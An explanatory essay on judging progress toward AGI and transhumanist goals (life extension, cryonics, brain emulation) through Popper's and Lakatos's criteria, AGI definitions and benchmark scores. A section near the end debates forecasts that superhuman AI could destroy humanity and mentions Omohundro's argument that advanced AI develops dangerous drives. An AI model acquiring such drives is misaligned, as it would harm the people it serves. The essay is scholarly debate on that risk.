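# How to judge progress in AGI research and transhumanist projects

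## The projects and why their progress is hard to judge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches human ability across a broad range of mental tasks, although researchers dispute the exact definition. Transhumanist projects are research efforts to take humans well past their present biological limits, for instance by greatly lengthening life or running a copy of a brain on a computer. Both pursue something that does not yet exist, or whose existence is disputed. People who invest in this work, regulate it or stake their health on it still have to decide whether it is getting closer to its goal.

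### How AGI got its name and its backers

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which the physicist Mark Gubrud warned that new technologies could set off an arms race among the great powers. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI systems, conscious or not, that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation.

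The people who made the phrase popular had not read Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other options less, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001, while *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Peter Voss as a third coiner. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the book and a conference series that began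 in 2006 then spread the term among researchers.

Computer scientists who adopted the new name were also complaining that their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They wanted to return to the original goal, according to Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else. But anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

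Funding for AGI research came later. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a conference talk on ways to build AGI and hesitated before saying the word, according to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*. That year he, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build it, and Google later bought the company. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up AGI in job interviews to see how candidates reacted, since many people found it "completely bonkers". OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter as the company's purpose. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. A week after the release, the older community replied in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that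 neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

### The transhumanist projects

Transhumanism is a movement whose stated aim is to use technology to overcome human physical and mental limits. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word in 1957, in an essay more about inner life than machines. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), a history by an anthropologist, traces the idea from Huxley through the cryonics enthusiasts of the 1960s and the Californian futurists of the 1980s to the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom helped found in 1998. Many scientists work on one of the projects below without accepting the label or the philosophy.

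Life extension research tries to slow, stop or reverse ageing, whereas ordinary medicine targets one disease at a time. Its candidate methods include drugs, gene therapies and, in Aubrey de Grey's SENS plan, repairing accumulated damage. Success could range from a few more healthy years to lifespans far beyond 122 years, the longest on record.

Cryonics organisations store bodies, or only heads, at very low temperature after legal death, hoping that future medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, made the case for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* in the 1960s. The main American provider is Alcor.

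Whole brain emulation, which advocates often call mind uploading, would involve scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Advocates hope the copy would keep the person's memories and character. Scanning can't settle the philosophical dispute over whether the copy would *be* that person.

Molecular manufacturing would build objects by putting each molecule in a chosen position. In the usual picture, tiny machines called assemblers do the building and also make more assemblers; Gubrud mentioned a copying time of perhaps fifteen minutes. It belongs with projects to change humans because many transhumanists expect it to supply tools for them, such as devices that repair cells.

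Cognitive enhancement means improving memory, attention or reasoning in healthy people through drugs, brain stimulation, implants or genetic selection. Many of these methods began as treatments for illness, so researchers have to show separately that the methods help healthy people.

AGI research and transhumanism share people as well as habits of thought. Goertzel served as vice chair of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ and applied AI to the genetics of longevity, according to IEET's *Consciousness and Thinking Machines* (2012). The AGI Conference scheduled a talk on a brain preservation prize and opening remarks by Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, for the same day in 2011.

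### Possibility, route and pace

Arguments about these projects tend to confuse three questions: whether the goal is possible, whether the current work leads to it, and how fast that work is moving and how far it still has to go.

Gubrud's discussion of assemblers shows that whether a technology is possible, which research leads to it and how close it is are separate questions. He took the possibility of assemblers seriously enough to build a theory of war on it, and he counted nanoelectronics, biotechnology and supramolecular chemistry (the study of how molecules join into larger structures) as steps towards them. But he also wrote that there was no race to build assemblers and that "no one is even close", and he thought a few decades was a reasonable guess for the work. Someone else could agree that assemblers are possible but deny that these three fields lead to them. For that person,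 quick progress in the fields would not be evidence that assemblers were getting closer. Nor would a dead end in all three show that assemblers are impossible, since there might be another way to make them.

In the dispute over language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text, it is even harder to separate how close AGI is from how to build it and whether it is possible at all. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) records a split between researchers who hold that current methods cannot reach AGI and others who hold that language models already embody it. Higher test scores would not answer two of the critics. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed, objects to the route but assumes that the goal is possible. He says a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet; it would be more compact than a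 person, read far less and learn better. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", as she told Scientific American.

### Why ordinary measures fail

An engineer can judge what a half-built bridge lacks by comparing it with finished ones, but there is no universally accepted AGI, emulated human brain or 150-year-old person to use for comparison. Humans do give AGI research an example of its goal, which makes the goal easier to test for than partial progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) thought it fairly straightforward to recognise human-level AGI, for example by a robot that can graduate from university, but found measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic". A robot that passes half the courses may have half of what it needs, or it may have passed only those that require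 no general intelligence. Twelve years later, Burnell and colleagues still saw no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI.

What counts as AGI also changes. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) repeats a joke among colleagues that once a problem is solved, it is no longer of interest to AGI. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after each advance to keep them apart, but that the leading companies now try to erase it.

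Feedback on these projects is slow. Legg gave even odds that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. He told TIME that he had first made this forecast more than two decades earlier and had not changed his mind. That date has still not come, and when it does, the outcome won't prove a single 50% forecast right or wrong. Feedback is even slower in ageing research. If a drug slowed ageing in forty-year-olds, it would take about half a century to see the effect on their deaths. Researchers therefore use surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as a blood marker, that stand in for the outcome that matters. Cryonics has no deadline. The futurist FM-2030 entered storage at Alcor on 8 July 2000, and a supporter can say in any year that the necessary medicine doesn't exist yet.

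Until they reach the goal, researchers point to intermediate results as steps towards it, but a real achievement may not lead there. Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else, so the founders of the AGI community considered it a diversion. Bryson points out, however, that many such narrow aims, including game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Judging a method to be too far from the goal is just as risky. *Toward the Starting Line* called the gap between deep learning and the goals of AGI "simply too big" for the usual step-by-step research, yet deep learning is the method behind the language models that some people now describe as AGI.

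How much those models advance the goal of general intelligence depends on how language relates to other abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because a system must learn a great deal about the world to do it well, and that mastering language opens the way to everything else. In people, however, language can be separated from other abilities, since patients with brain damage can lose their words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models show no such clean separation. Fluent text is a bigger step towards general intelligence if he is right than if the human pattern is the better guide, and fluency alone cannot show which is the case.

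The people who know most about AI systems often have a stake in how progress is judged. AI companies frequently keep the inner workings of new systems secret, so their own staff know the most about them. For OpenAI, the definition of AGI also had financial consequences. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) cites press reports of an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. By the launch of Astra, the term no longer had any effect in the contract, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman describing it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *The Myth of AGI* (2025), by Hanna and Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build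 it.

People outside the largest companies also have a stake in how progress is judged. Goertzel, who thinks Astra lacks a creative spark, leads a rival effort to build AGI. Max More, a philosopher who did much to shape transhumanism, has also run Alcor, a cryonics organization. Critics build reputations on their doubts. Any of them may be right, but anyone judging progress needs independent evidence.

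### Who needs to know

Musser says investors have put trillions of dollars into the pursuit of AGI, and a funder who mistakes a minor approach for the main one leaves too little money for the alternatives. Public funders face the same choice on a smaller scale when they weigh research on ageing itself against research on single diseases. Beliefs about how close a technology is can also affect how soon it arrives. Gubrud expected a race to build assemblers to start once they seemed achievable with, say, five years of effort, and expected sceptics to control the funding and ask for immediate payoffs until then.

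Some official policies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell warned in Scientific American that changing the definition could change how those policies apply. A government may write rules for machines nobody can build if it overrates progress, or have no rules ready for new machines if it underrates progress. Patients have less room for error than governments. Someone with a disease of old age may pay for an unproven treatment, or put off an ordinary one in the hope of something better, and a dying person considering cryonics has to decide before knowing whether it will work.

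### The kinds of evidence

Philosophers of science, notably Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, proposed general criteria for distinguishing research that is advancing from research that only explains away its failures. Definitions of AGI can serve as yardsticks if they are precise enough to apply. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored, indicate present ability. Trends in benchmark scores help in judging pace, as do dated predictions, which anyone can score once the date has passed. The histories of earlier AI programmes help more in judging route, because they show what became of intermediate results that once looked promising.

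Expert panels and judges in public contests have assessed particular transhumanist plans. Trials in animals and humans test treatments for ageing and methods of enhancement, while experiments on preserved and simulated brains provide evidence on whether cryonics and brain emulation are possible. In both AGI research and transhumanism, studies of the promises, funding and interests of the people making claims help a reader decide how much weight to give a claim that nobody can yet check.

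## Falsifiability, research programmes and other philosophical criteria

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. A single contrary case can refute a universal theory, but favourable cases can never prove it, because the next case may go against it. Popper therefore expected people to state in advance what would make them give up a position. Lakatos (1968) writes in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that Popper saw the refusal of Marxists and Freudians to do so as intellectual dishonesty.

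An unfalsifiable claim can still be meaningful and even true. But if it is false, nobody will ever find out, so people can make it with no risk of being proved wrong.

### What a claim rules out

Whether a claim about AGI or life extension is falsifiable often depends on a word or two. One working system would verify "Someone will build AGI some day", but no number of failures could refute it, because the claim sets no deadline. "No machine will ever do X" covers every machine at every time, so no number of failures can prove it, but one machine that does X refutes it. A claim that a specific method will succeed by a specific date can be verified or refuted, because it covers a finite period.

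| Claim | What would verify it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build AGI some day | One working AGI | Nothing |
| No machine will ever do X | Nothing | One machine that does X |
| This method will reach X by the end of 2030 | The method reaches X in time | 2030 ends and the method has not reached X |
| There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | No single outcome | No single outcome |

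The last row is Shane Legg's forecast. Anyone can score such probabilities once a forecaster has made many of them.

Enthusiasts can protect a claim from refutation by dropping its date or by denying that they made a prediction. Max More, the former head of Alcor, has written that transhumanism relies on very general expectations of continued technical advance but predicts nothing specific. Bengoetxea (2025), in *Miseria del transhumanismo*, replies that a movement which only hopes for better futures in general asserts only what any other movement could assert.

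Sceptics who say "never" take a bigger risk, but they too have ways to avoid being refuted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call his remarks on ambiguity and context astoundingly prescient. But Dreyfus also suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and he wrote that nothing could then be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". Digital computers went on to surpass all human players at chess. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that such achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues give him no credit for this, because the 1965 paper strongly suggests that he had claimed exactly that. A sceptic can also avoid refutation by adding the word "really". "No machine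 will ever understand Chinese" is a risky claim if a good enough conversation would count against it, but changing "understand" to "really understand" removes the risk if no behaviour would then count.

Even a well-worded claim can survive a result that seems to contradict it, because every test relies on other assumptions. Lakatos imagined astronomers who find planets around a distant radio star in positions that the best theory of gravity rules out. They know the positions only through a theory of radio optics, so they could blame that theory instead. Tests of AI have the same structure. Suppose a sceptic holds that a certain machine lacks general intelligence (T1), and everyone agrees that only a system with general intelligence can pass a certain exam (T2). Together, T1 and T2 imply that the machine will fail. If it passes, at least one of them must be false, but the result doesn't show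 which. An enthusiast will give up T1, and a sceptic will give up T2. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, hardly anyone concluded that the machine had general intelligence. People concluded instead that chess doesn't require it.

### Lakatos's test of novel prediction

The philosopher Imre Lakatos concluded that a refutation is not by itself a good reason to abandon a theory. He proposed judging whole research programmes, which are series of theories with shared commitments. Researchers refuse to give up these commitments, which he called the hard core. When a prediction fails, they instead change other assumptions, which he called the protective belt.

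When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the law of gravity, which belonged to the hard core, and changed the protective belt by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and at least some come true, and degenerating if they lead to no new predictions or only false ones. His standard example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially developed society. When it broke out in Russia, Marxists devised an explanation afterwards.

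The prediction must be one that neither rival programmes nor common opinion would have made. Lakatos at first also required that the fact be unknown, but Einstein would then get no credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar later relaxed the rule, so that a known fact counts if the researchers did not design the hard core to explain it. By the same reasoning, a high score on a test that developers built their AI system to pass is weaker evidence than a success at something they never had in mind.

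For Popper a theory is either scientific or not, while for Lakatos being scientific is a matter of degree, and a programme's standing can change. Lakatos warned that a degenerating programme may recover, as neural networks did after many AI researchers had given up on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts an awkward example from his own circle. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that explaining group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating programme in comparison with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported massive differences in scores between one generation and its children or grandchildren, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

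### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, pointed out that the test has no practical force if a degenerating programme can recover. Without a time limit, nobody knows when to apply the test, since what looks like degeneration may come just before a long advance. But any time limit is open to the question Feyerabend put to Lakatos in *Consolations for the Specialist*: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He thought this left the standards as only a "verbal ornament".

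Lakatos answered that he was appraising research programmes, not advising researchers. He said researchers may stay with a degenerating programme if they openly admit its failures. Feyerabend compared this to a state whose police may call people criminals but never arrest anyone. Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing a full reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the dilemma as an open problem.

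The dilemma is less serious for people deciding on these projects than for a general theory of science. A funder does not need a time limit that would have been right for Newton, because budgets and rival proposals already impose one. If the researchers said what they expected to achieve in five years, the funder can hold them to it without concluding that the idea has failed. Lakatos's demand for open admission of failure also matters more than Feyerabend allowed, because a record of failed predictions is useful to an investor or a patient even when it does not show that the research should stop.

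Some programmes produce neither successes nor failures for a long time. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that it is wrong to call them degenerating and proposes a third category, the stagnant programme, with parts of fundamental physics as the main examples. A theory in physics may require experiments at energies that no affordable machine can reach. Branahl sets four conditions:

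- Researchers in the programme themselves see the lack of new evidence as a problem.
- No rival programme is making progress on the same question.
- The obstacle lies outside the programme, in technology, money or human mental capacity, and not in a bad theory or method.
- The question is important enough that many researchers continue to work on it.

A stagnant programme cannot be judged good or bad, because there is nothing to base a judgement on. To count as stagnant, a programme must face an external obstacle, and this is the hardest condition to apply. Every struggling programme can blame a lack of money or instruments, and people usually disagree about whether that is the real reason. Branahl says pseudoscience can never count as stagnant because its obstacles are always internal, but this helps only someone who already knows which programmes are pseudoscience.

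Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, dealt with the problem of waiting by separating the decision to accept a theory, which means treating it as though it were true, from the decision to pursue it, which means thinking it worth working on. In *Progress and its Problems* (1977), he tied acceptance to how many important problems an approach has solved so far, and pursuit to how quickly it is now solving them. Researchers can therefore have good reason to work on a young approach that has too few results to be accepted. Laudan also let researchers change more than Lakatos did. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* notes that Laudan thought even hard cores were open to modification.

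Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it applies well to transhumanist projects. A foundation can pay for research on preserving brains without accepting that cryonics works. A patient who gives up an ordinary treatment for an experimental one is acting as if the experimental one should already be accepted. One difficulty is that an approach that has achieved little can easily show a fast rate of progress, since solving even one small problem greatly improves its record.

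### From theories to engineering goals

Popper and Lakatos had theories in mind, which are meant to be true. Engineers aim to make something work, and they can succeed with a poor theory or fail with a good one. Steam engines pumped water out of mines long before physicists understood heat.

Armstrong and colleagues treat a plan as a conditional prediction that it will achieve its goal if someone carries it out. Their example is the plan to create AI through whole brain emulation. This prediction is falsifiable in principle, because someone could carry out the plan without achieving the goal. In practice, nobody has scanned a whole human brain in the necessary detail, so the prediction has never been tested. A large plan can go untested for decades. It is more informative to break the plan into steps, each with its own prediction, and see how the early ones turn out.

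Lakatos's terms also apply to cryonics, with some adjustment. Its hard core is that a well-preserved brain retains a person's memories and character, and that future medicine could restore them. The choice of chemicals and cooling methods belongs to the protective belt. If supporters introduced better chemicals only in response to the latest complaint about ice damage, the programme would be degenerating. If they predicted which structures would survive, against the expectations of other biologists, and microscopes showed that they were right, it would be progressive in that respect. Supporters could call the revival part of the programme stagnant, since it depends on medicine that doesn't exist, but it would have trouble meeting Branahl's conditions because the wait for that medicine is part of the proposal, not an unforeseen obstacle, and few scientists work on revival.

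A progressive programme may also be nowhere near its goal. Lakatos's test shows whether researchers are learning from their failures, which bears on whether they have found a good approach, but it doesn't measure how far they are from the goal. Newtonian physics made confirmed predictions for two centuries before Einstein's theory replaced it.

### Is AGI research degenerating?

The shifting meaning of AGI has led to the charge that the research is degenerating in Lakatos's sense, because each change of definition followed a disappointment and the later ones predicted nothing. On this account, before 2020 AGI meant human-level ability in all mental domains, and the accepted test was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. When language models learned to converse but still reasoned and planned badly, researchers declared the test inadequate and proposed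 graded levels of ability. By this argument, that change was acceptable because the new levels came with measurable expectations. The later changes were definitions based on economic output and then, in 2026, the assertion that existing systems already qualify, with understanding, embodiment and autonomy no longer required.

OpenAI's economic definition of AGI appeared in its 2018 charter, before the disappointments that supposedly produced it. Also, a research programme is a set of theories with a common hard core, whereas AGI is a goal that rival programmes share. Ben Goertzel and the companies that build ever larger language models disagree about almost everything except that goal, so renaming or redescribing it does not change any programme's protective belt. The charge applies better to announcements. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang declared, without a definition or a test, that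 AGI had arrived, they made no prediction that could fail.

A common reply is that people argue more about a destination as they approach it. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, an essay from January 2025, compares AGI to a holiday in New York. From far away everyone agrees on the direction, but closer in the travellers have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which show. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has made the same argument. Toner writes in *The term AGI is almost useless* that it once seemed possible that nobody would need to settle whether AGI had to match or exceed humans, or whether it had to do all tasks or only mental ones. Those details have since come to matter. In her view, today's best systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

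The comparison weakens the charge of degeneration because it explains why the arguments could have grown even if the research is going well. It is much weaker as evidence that AGI is near, because people also argue about the details of distant goals. Philosophers, for example, have disputed for decades whether an emulated brain would be the same person, and nobody is close to emulating one. Travellers to New York can also check their position on a map, and AGI researchers have no equivalent.

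*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, uses Lakatos to ask when critics of AI may fairly raise their demands after a machine meets them. Its example of fair practice is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. When he published the first version in 2019, the best systems scored about 5% and people scored near the maximum. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in early 2025, and the leading models took about a year to approach human level on it. A third, interactive version followed in March 2026, with leading models at first scoring below 1%. The essay likens the series to a progressive research programme because each version comes with a positive account of what is missing and a test that machines can pass. It contrasts this with critics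 who respond to every success with a new reason why the machine still isn't intelligent.

That standard is fair to both sides but a little too lenient on the tests, because test makers can probably always find some task that current machines do badly. In Lakatos's terms, the risky prediction would be that systems which fail the new puzzles also fail at something else, such as learning an unfamiliar job, and that systems which pass them improve at it. The series is progressive only if such predictions come true. One argument for the charge of degeneration was that models' early scores of about 1% on the second version were a sign that such systems cannot deal with new problems. The speed with which models then mastered that version counts against this argument.

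### Transhumanism and prophecy

*Is transhumanism good science, bad science, or pseudoscience?* (Gouw, 2022), a chapter in a book on religious transhumanism, gives three possible answers to its title question. Popper would need two tests to choose between them. Falsifiability separates science from non-science, and criteria such as the boldness of the predictions separate good science from bad. Lakatos used a single scale with pseudoscience at the bottom. On either approach the question is too broad for one answer, since transhumanism includes a moral outlook, forecasts about history and several kinds of laboratory research. The critics who called SENS pseudoscience made a narrower claim, about a single plan.

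Bengoetxea criticises the forecasts using Popper's attack on historicism, the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell the future. Popper's central argument is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and no rational method can predict what people will come to know, because predicting it would mean knowing it already. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history. Popper also distinguished laws, which hold without exception, from trends, which last only as long as certain conditions do. Someone who projects a trend far ahead as if it were a law is making a prophecy.

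In Bengoetxea's view, the best-known transhumanist forecast does exactly this. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a "singularity" around 2045, when technical change becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. He bases this on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and on his own "law of accelerating returns", which extends exponential growth to technology in general. Bengoetxea says that neither is a scientific law, and adds four objections to the forecast:

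- Some problems have no algorithm, and others would take hopelessly long to compute. Better hardware also depends on mining, materials and huge amounts of capital.
- In complex systems, tiny differences at the start can lead to wildly different results.
- Computer simulations simplify nature, so success in a simulation may not carry over.
- No process on Earth seems able to grow exponentially forever.

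He concludes that transhumanism has neither laws nor predictions and amounts to speculative wishful thinking.

The argument about trends is a sound objection to predicting a fixed date such as 2045. The four objections are weaker. Problems that no algorithm can solve may be unsolvable for humans too, so they don't show that machines must fall short of human ability, and a ceiling on growth matters only if it is low. Popper's premise about knowledge also counts against sceptics, because if nobody can predict what scientists will learn, nobody can know that they will fail to slow ageing this century. The critique doesn't apply to most of the laboratory work, which tests conditional predictions of the kind Popper approved of, such as "Mice that receive this drug will live longer than mice that don't."

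### Can anyone test a forecast of catastrophe?

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is superhuman AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence, but this one is not. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* likewise objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support an extraordinary claim with a string of thought experiments.

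Taken literally, the title is falsifiable, because it would be false if someone built a superhuman AI and people survived. But that test comes too late to be useful, and if the claim is true, no one will survive to confirm it. The more serious complaint is that the theory predicts too little about the years before the catastrophe, when people could still test it.

Defenders reply that a claim can be hard to check without being false. The opposite forecast, that superhuman AI will turn out fine, is also hard to check, because only a disaster would refute it. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to its insistence that only empirical evidence counts, since an argument can also succeed or fail on its reasoning. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, suspects that some people who dismiss the danger think it right to ignore even though they do not consider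 it negligible. He argues that uncertainty with such high stakes is enough to justify caution and research.

Chappell's argument supports precautions, but not the near certainty expressed in the book's title. Readers should worry when either side combines great confidence with no early test. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes a more modest criticism, since an unsettled question can still have an answer. In an earlier paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain dangerous drives. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that paper much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Both sides could improve their position by saying what they expect of systems weaker than the ones they disagree about.

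### Finding predictions in philosophical arguments

Some arguments about AI seem to predict nothing. Armstrong and colleagues propose looking for the most reasonable falsifiable claim that such an argument, or the intuition behind it, would support. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because of Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas thought humans can see the truth of such sentences and machines cannot. This puts no limit on what a machine can do in practice, but it suggests a weaker prediction, that advanced AI systems will have trouble with self-reference.

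Objections to AGI are often less dramatic when restated as claims about what a machine could not do. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance, but this does not rule out a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet. Alison Gopnik's statement that there is no such thing as general intelligence raises the same question of what a machine would be unable to do if she is right.

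Their main example is the Chinese room, which John Searle described in 1980. He imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, and himself locked in a room, following the program's instructions on paper without knowing any Chinese. From outside, the answers would look the same. Searle argued that nobody in the room understands Chinese, and that a computer running the program would not understand it either. The argument depends on the intuition that following rules for symbols is different from understanding them, and many philosophers do not share it. The argument is also compatible with a computer matching all human behaviour, so no performance could refute it.

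Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three predictions from the paper and the intuitions around it. The first is that philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI. The second is that the leading approach of Searle's time, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for symbols, would fail. A program called SHRDLU, for instance, had symbols labelled "red" and "block" and could respond to a request to pick up a big red block, but Searle's criticism implies that such labels gave researchers a false impression of understanding. The third prediction is that a team using brain-like components is more likely to build a machine that passes the Turing test before a team using ordinary programming does, if only brain-like things understand and understanding is hard to fake.

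In 2014 they judged the first two predictions correct, because researchers had moved away from hand-written symbols, and thought it too early to judge the race. The verdict on the symbolic approach is reasonable. The prediction about philosophy is hedged with "may help", so almost nothing could have refuted it, and the decline of one method does not show that philosophers contributed to the next. The brain-like team has since done badly in the race, at least on a literal reading, because fluent language models run on ordinary digital chips. A defender of Searle could reply that these models are neural networks, which take some inspiration from the brain, or could give up the assumption that understanding is hard to fake. Searle's thought experiment never needed that assumption, since the program in the room fakes understanding perfectly.

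## Definitions of AGI used as yardsticks

Testing a prediction about AGI requires a definition precise enough to decide which machines would count. Such a definition specifies which abilities to test, which humans to compare the machine with and how to combine the results. The same machine can therefore be rated differently under two definitions, even when everyone agrees about what it can do. For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is 57% of the way to AGI on one measure and 24% on another, though both figures are calculated from the same domain scores.

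In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count and concludes that the best-known ones measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity with different degrees of accuracy.

### What the main definitions count

The simplest definitions describe AGI as a system that performs at least as well as humans on most mental tasks. They don't specify which tasks or which humans, so anyone who claims success can choose both.

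Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by depth, or how well they perform, and by breadth. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10%, a "virtuoso" the top 1%, and a "superhuman" system beats everyone. A chess program can be superhuman and still narrow. DeepMind's researchers rated the leading language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI and thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by the term. They described what a good set of tests would need but did not supply one.

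DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty, producing a profile rather than a single score. The framework sets no threshold for AGI, and even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. The paper's example profiles describe imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and knowledge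 of one's own thinking are still scarce.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is appealing because it measures something with obvious consequences for society. But a company may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheaper, not because it is as intelligent, and some mental abilities have no market price. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that economic value also depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

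The economist Basil Halperin suggests using real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to detect AGI. Faster growth tends to raise real rates, by about one point for each extra percentage point of growth, according to the rule of thumb he gave Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The growth some AI executives talk about would push real rates to around 10%. They have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 barely moved them. Halperin's measure is quick and hard to manipulate, but it shows what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and a machine could match human abilities well before businesses learned to use it.

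*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It measures this across ten domains of mental ability, each worth a tenth of the total score. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on which test scores rise and fall together in people. The table shows how much of each domain two OpenAI models had mastered.

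| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

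Many of the tasks, such as recalling the gist of a story some time after hearing it, are easy for people. The score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so it does not predict how many jobs a system could do. Its main weakness is that it relies on a theory of human abilities. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably reasons well too, so a short test of a person is informative. Nobody has shown that abilities are correlated in the same way in machines, so a high score may tell us less about a machine than about a person.

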